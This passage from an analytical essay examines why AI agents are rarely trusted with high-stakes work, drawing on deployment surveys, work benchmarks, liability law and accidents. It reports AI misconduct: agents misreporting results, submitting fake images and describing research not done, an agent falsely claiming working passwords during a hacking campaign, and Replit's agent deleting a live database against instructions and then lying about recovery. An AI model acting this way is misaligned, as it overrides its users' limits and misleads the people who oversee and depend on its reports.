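Official standards for agents are at an early stage. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry standards and research on agents' security and identity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports the most agreement so far on attribution, where developers increasingly give agents their own identity credentials. It describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature. KAoS had a similar gap, since it could block a forbidden action but could not yet respond to a missed obligation.

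Lawyers had provided a basic legal service for software agents two years before Bradshaw's group asked for such services. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew of it or reviewed its terms.

Courts have also tended to reject the idea that a program is responsible for itself. In a 2024 case before a British Columbia tribunal, Air Canada suggested that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about refunds, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

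Liability is harder to settle when the company that uses an agent blames the company that made it. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can then claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent. The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not a business's financial losses. A manufacturer whose agent ordered far too many bearings would therefore have to rely on its contract with the agent's supplier. The European Commission also proposed separate liability rules for AI but withdrew them in 2025.

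### Better models or better surroundings?

Anthropic says that always-on agents have returned largely because of better models. According to its guide, the latest models are more reliable at interpreting what a user wants and checking in at the right time, and they are cheaper, especially for long jobs. On one test of long coding tasks, each solved task cost 78% less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with its predecessor, Opus 5. Typical work cost 40% less. Anthropic has an interest in praising its models, but it also sells the infrastructure around them.

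The timing supports Anthropic's explanation. Databases, timers, logs and digital signatures were familiar long before 2026, yet few people built always-on agents with them. Their availability alone can't explain why such agents became common when they did.

Language models can now also do much of the translation that Bradshaw's group expected infrastructure to handle. The group imagined agents carrying phrasebooks to explain foreign terms, and it adopted DAML partly so that agents could share definitions. CoAX needed a specially built agent to translate between two formats for sensor data.

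Anthropic's guide is mostly about the parts around the model, some of which do things that no model could do alone. Even a clever model can't remember a session that nobody stored. Li proved that it also can't distinguish a lost request from a slow one. A spending limit is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

| Limit | Relief from better models | Relief from better surroundings |
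|---|---|---|
| Planning from a request in plain English | Nearly all | Little |
| Understanding another agent's terms | Most | Common message formats |
| Fatal mistakes in long tasks | Much | Tests that catch errors early |
| Forgetting between sessions | Better use of records | The records themselves |
| Losing work in a crash | Almost none | Nearly all |
| Ordering twice after a lost reply | Some, through careful checking | Request keys, where services accept them |
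| Impostors | Little | Signatures and logins |
| Overspending | Some | Firm limits |

Free movement isn't in the table because neither kind of progress did much for it, and agents turned out mostly not to need it.

The two kinds of progress also depend on each other. Uszok and colleagues called the growing intelligence of agents "both a boon and a danger", because an agent that can do more without supervision can also do more damage. Owners had little reason to install a domain manager and guards for an agent that only sorted email, but they have much more reason to do so for one that can pay suppliers and write to customers. Bradshaw's group seems to have been largely right about what capable agents would need, but it built these services before agents were capable enough for many people to want them.

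## What agents are trusted to do

Bradshaw's group concluded in 2001 that people rarely used agents for critical, long-lived or high-risk tasks, or for collaborations among large numbers of agents. Parts of that conclusion are out of date, since some agents now work for days and some work in teams of thousands, but a long job isn't necessarily an important one. Researchers now have figures, unavailable in 2001, on how far people trust agents with work where a mistake would do real harm.

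### What makes work high-stakes

The stakes of a task depend on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how soon someone would notice. A wrong figure in a draft report is harmless if the author corrects it before sending the report, but a wrong amount in a payment may be impossible to correct by the time anyone sees it.

Suppose the furniture shop's agent makes a mistake in 1% of everything it does. The average cost of one mistake is

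*dR* + (1 − *d*)*H*,

where *d* is the chance that somebody notices in time, *R* is the cost of putting the mistake right, and *H* is the harm if nobody notices in time. The shop could use the agent to draft replies to customers, which the owner reads before sending, or to pay suppliers without approval. Assume that either job saves the owner $2 of working time per item:

| | Drafting replies | Paying suppliers |
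|---|---|---|
| Chance of noticing in time (*d*) | 95% | 50% |
| Cost of putting it right (*R*) | $3 | $50 |
| Harm otherwise (*H*) | $50 | $2,000 |
| Average cost of a mistake | $5.35 | $1,025 |
| Savings on 1,000 items | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss on 1,000 items | $54 | $10,250 |
| Failure rate at which the agent stops being worthwhile | 37% | 0.2% |

With the same reliability in both jobs, the agent is well worth using for drafting but would cause heavy losses if it handled payments. To break even on payments, it would have to make about one-fifth as many mistakes.

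The owner could also approve each payment before it is sent. If checking a payment takes $1 worth of the owner's time and catches 19 in 20 mistakes, the expected loss falls to about $510 per 1,000 payments. Even after counting $1,000 for the owner's time, the shop is almost $500 better off. Approval can therefore make an agent worth using for payments long before it is reliable enough to make them alone.

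A single $200,000 mistake could close the shop, so its owner may reasonably refuse to risk one even if the average looks good. The calculation counts only the shop's own losses, so the shop may trust the agent too much if the agent's mistakes mostly hurt other people.

### How companies use agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and kept the answers about 86 systems that companies were using or piloting. They also interviewed 20 teams. Not every respondent answered every question, so the percentages come from smaller groups.

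Of the systems with an answer on this point, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Almost all (92.5%) served people rather than other software, and about half of the systems served the company's own employees. Several teams said they had started with employees because mistakes would do less damage there and someone could correct them quickly.

Agents were nevertheless used in important industries. Finance and banking accounted for 44% of the systems and technology for 48% (a system could count in several fields). But in 16 of the 20 interviews, developers had fixed the order of the main steps in advance. For example, an agent that prepared requests for health insurers to approve treatment could decide how to do each step, but it always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, then identified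 risks.

The sample came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events for agent builders, and it covers April to November 2025. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as estimates for all agents. But builders who attend such events are probably more adventurous than average, so the typical company may have been even more cautious.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines records of what agents did instead of asking their builders. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public service in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. About 80% of the calls came from agents with some visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only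 0.8% appeared to do something irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

That last figure amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. If such actions were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls in a job would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain jobs, but a low rate per call doesn't show that most jobs are free of them.

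Claude's risk ratings also deserve some suspicion. On a scale from 1 to 10, it gave agents that traded cryptocurrency on their own an average of only 2.2, which would be strangely low if they were trading someone's savings. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated, or whether a person later reviewed an agent's work.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. New users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions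 in advance to watching and stepping in, which is reasonable when they can undo changes to the code.

People were less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's public service, a person had some part in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. One reason is that people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one. As a result, the agents got the least supervision on the tasks where they were most likely to go wrong.

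### Does trust lag behind ability?

Anthropic argues that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. It notes that the longest stretches of work in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours.

This comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because a horizon measures how long a task takes a human, and an agent running for 42 minutes could do several hours of human work. A 50% chance of success is also a weak reason to leave an agent unsupervised.

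Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The longest stretches of work also grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that users were gradually learning to trust models they already had. But mistakes in coding are unusually easy to recover from, and a programmer's willingness to let an agent run for an hour is weak evidence of what a hospital should allow.

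People have since given agents longer jobs. In a later study of Claude Code, covering October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which one engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and an installer. The stakes were still low, because Anthropic could have thrown the prototype away if it hadn't worked.

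### Tests on real jobs

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether agents could take over its staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague. The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

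In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A colleague who handed in this work would have to redo it, but a reader who didn't check the setup could easily have believed the finding.

An average of 65% is further from acceptable work than it may seem. If a task has 20 independent requirements, an agent needs about a 97% chance of meeting each one to meet them all half the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but one serious mistake can still make the rest of the work useless.

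*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November and found that none met the standard for an employee. The six included the two named in the title, which led Epoch's general index of model ability.

Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart from Epoch's test when Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that task. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents can do, the test will always consist of work they can't yet do, which makes total success unlikely. The removed task is probably better evidence of what Epoch trusts agents with than the scores on the remaining tasks.

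### Would a client pay for it?

The Remote Labor Index applies a simpler test to a wider range of work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 projects in 23 freelance fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, explains in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. The agent gets credit only if its work is at least as good.

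The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. That is fast progress, and newer models may do better, but a client who gave Fable 5 a random selection of these projects would still have had to reject about five in six of the results.

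新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that the judges saw Fable 5's work on only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed all the others, its score would be 14.6%. The report also describes a second agent in Fable 5's harness that acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending them back for correction. Part of the improvement since 2025 may therefore have come from the harness rather than the model.

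AI models also judged the work, and they gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that people gave it. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D design, and a judge could discover this only by opening the design itself. Giving the job to an agent doesn't save much if the cheapest way to check the work is to hire a professional.

Cost can then become a serious problem even when each attempt is cheap. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount each time and succeeded 16% of the time, each acceptable project would cost about $940, while the professionals charged about $600 on average. The $940 is an upper limit on the agent's own cost, since it may have spent less than its budget, but it leaves out the cost of finding the good projects among the bad ones.

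### Professional work is harder still

Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis that puts agents in simulated workplaces for up to eight hours. In the finance exercise, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in some 2,000 files. When the test launched in early November 2026, the best model succeeded at 12% of the work overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

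The 206 tasks were hard by design, so a low score doesn't mean that an accountant has no use for an agent. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tasks cover 11 fields where the best models should be most valuable, and deliberately leave out fields such as government and real estate.

In Google DeepMind's test of professional work, agents receive drawings, maps, scans and spreadsheets, and must produce a finished report or presentation. One task is to find inconsistencies between the plans and elevations of a five-storey building. According to *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (Spider's Web, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 came first, meeting 56.6% of the harder requirements. Like Epoch's figures, this is an average over requirements, not the share of projects without mistakes.

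In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that agents could do well on all these tests and still not be ready to work alone, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. An employee also has to find out what the client wants, notice when the instructions have changed and deal with whatever comes back the next month. The tests leave out most of this, as well as the consequences of being wrong.

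### Programs that already have critical jobs

People trusted some autonomous programs with critical work even before 2001. In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control the spacecraft Deep Space 1, some 60 million miles from Earth. Engineers gave it goals, and it planned its own activities and diagnosed simulated faults. A timing bug froze it partway through, so the engineers stopped it and completed the experiment with a shorter run a few days later. They could risk letting a very capable agent run an expensive spacecraft partly because they could take back control.

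Other critical programs are much simpler. They meet Franklin and Graesser's broad definition of an agent, but they mostly choose among actions that their designers fixed in advance:

| Program | What it decides alone | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in use since 1980 | In automatic mode, when to fire at an incoming missile | Short range, and the crew chooses the mode |
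| Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump, approved in 2016 | How much background insulin to deliver, adjusted every few minutes | The patient enters meals, and the pump leaves automatic mode if its readings are unreliable |
| Google's data-centre cooling system, announced in 2018 | How to adjust the cooling equipment, every five minutes | A separate control system checks each action, and operators can take over |

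None of these programs moves between machines or keeps up relationships with other agents, and people can switch all of them off. They have every limit on the 2001 list, yet people trust them with lives or expensive equipment. This is strong evidence that the limits alone don't keep a program out of critical work. Each program has a job narrow enough to test thoroughly and a fallback for when something goes wrong.

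Language-model agents have less freedom in critical work. The insurance agent in Pan and colleagues' interviews handles medical records, but people check results that seem doubtful and a random sample of the rest. Another agent diagnoses faults in companies' computer systems, and an engineer decides whether to carry out its recommendation. Only one of the 20 agents, which maintains computer infrastructure, can explore freely. It works in a sandbox, and its changes must pass automatic tests before they can affect anything outside.

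Research is a partial exception. A computer could check the whole Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI's agents produced. An error would have wasted OpenAI's time and money but damaged nothing outside the company, so the work wasn't high-stakes in the sense used here, even though the problem was important.

Agents do much worse at research that is harder to check. Inc. Russia reports on a Carnegie Mellon experiment in which nine AI systems each tackled 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems. About 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, mostly because they described work the system hadn't done, which is a much bigger problem than leaving work incomplete. The main judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine systems and came first. Scientists agreed with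 its assessments of quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the exact numbers may be wrong.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The agent sometimes said it had found working passwords when the passwords didn't work.

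An unreliable agent suited the hackers because most of the harm fell on other people. If a break-in failed, they lost little and could try another target. The expected loss from an agent's mistakes can therefore be small for its user and large for everyone else, so a user's high trust in an agent doesn't always mean it is safe.

### Two failures of trusted programs

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Staff had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the new instructions set off an old piece of code that kept sending orders without checking whether earlier ones had gone through, which led to about four million trades. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new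 software from the other seven servers, which made those servers run the old code as well.

The program followed fixed rules, so Foster would not call it an agent, but its failure still shows why it matters how quickly people notice a mistake. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so stopping the program five minutes earlier would have saved about $50 million. None of the three limits of 2001 had kept the firm from trusting the program, which would have been safer if it had been easier to stop.

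A language-model agent caused a smaller accident in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a company that hosts software. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin, falsely, that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it.

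Lemkin's instruction was only text in the context window. After the deletion, Replit began automatically separating the database an agent uses during development from the live one. A better model would have been less likely to delete the data, which lowers the failure rate in the shop's calculation, while separate databases would have lowered *H* by making the same mistake far less damaging.

### Do the three limits cause the confinement?

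A long-lasting relationship with each supplier would help the shop's payment agent recognise a false invoice, and a record of completed steps would help it avoid paying twice after a crash. Letting it move to the supplier's computer would achieve nothing. Even with the relationships and the record, the owner couldn't sensibly let the agent pay alone if it still got 1% of payments wrong for other reasons, such as misreading an amount.

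So the three limits matter mainly when they make a mistake more likely or more harmful, and they are only one of many sources of mistakes. The people building agents seem to agree that reliability is the larger problem. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 38% ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The survey had no questions about the limits of 2001, and developers may underrate legal problems that their employers' lawyers deal with. But if weak relationships or restricted movement had been holding their agents back, developers would probably have complained about them more in the interviews.

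The interviews also suggest that agents are short-lived because they are unreliable. Developers kept them to a few steps and a fixed procedure because they didn't trust them to do more. Bradshaw's group seems to have partly reversed cause and effect when it argued that people won't give agents important work because they are short-lived. Unreliability also explains why agents got longer jobs as models improved, even though they were still as easy to switch off.

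**Liability** gives companies another reason to be careful. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, and a company whose agent sends money to the wrong account can't expect the supplier to accept that the agent was to blame. But liability mostly makes mistakes more expensive, so a company can still use an agent that rarely fails, just as it hires employees whose mistakes it is responsible for.

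**Regulation** can rule out some uses even if the agent is very reliable. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A bank may therefore need a person to take part in loan decisions. In a quarter of Pan and colleagues' interviews, the security and compliance requirements of older systems limited what the agent could do or where the company could use it.

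**Cost** seems to explain less. The teams said running an agent cost very little compared with paying the experts whose time it saved, such as doctors and senior engineers. Cost matters more for projects like those in the Remote Labor Index, where a client might pay for several failures before getting one usable result, but even there the underlying problem is that the agent fails so often.

Some of the 2001 conclusion remains true almost by definition. An agent that can't move freely won't do work that requires free movement, and agents that can't trust one another won't collaborate on work that requires trust. For critical work in general, unreliability explains the confinement better, and law and liability explain much of what is left. The limits still block some particular kinds of work, though not always the same kinds as in 2001. Termination appears twice in the table because accidents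 and deliberate stops have different effects:

| Limit | Work it blocked in 2001 | Work it blocks now |
|---|---|---|
| Weak peer relationships | Most lasting cooperation between agents of different organisations | Small, repeated deals with unknown agents, where nobody would go to court over a broken promise |
| Restricted movement | Searching and bargaining on many companies' machines in one trip | Very little, because agents can send requests or short programs instead |
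| Termination by accident | Jobs lasting weeks, unless developers built their own recovery system | Unattended payments and orders through services that can't recognise a repeated request |
| Termination on purpose | Little that anyone documented | Work in which stopping halfway is itself dangerous, such as controlling a patient's medication without a safe fallback |
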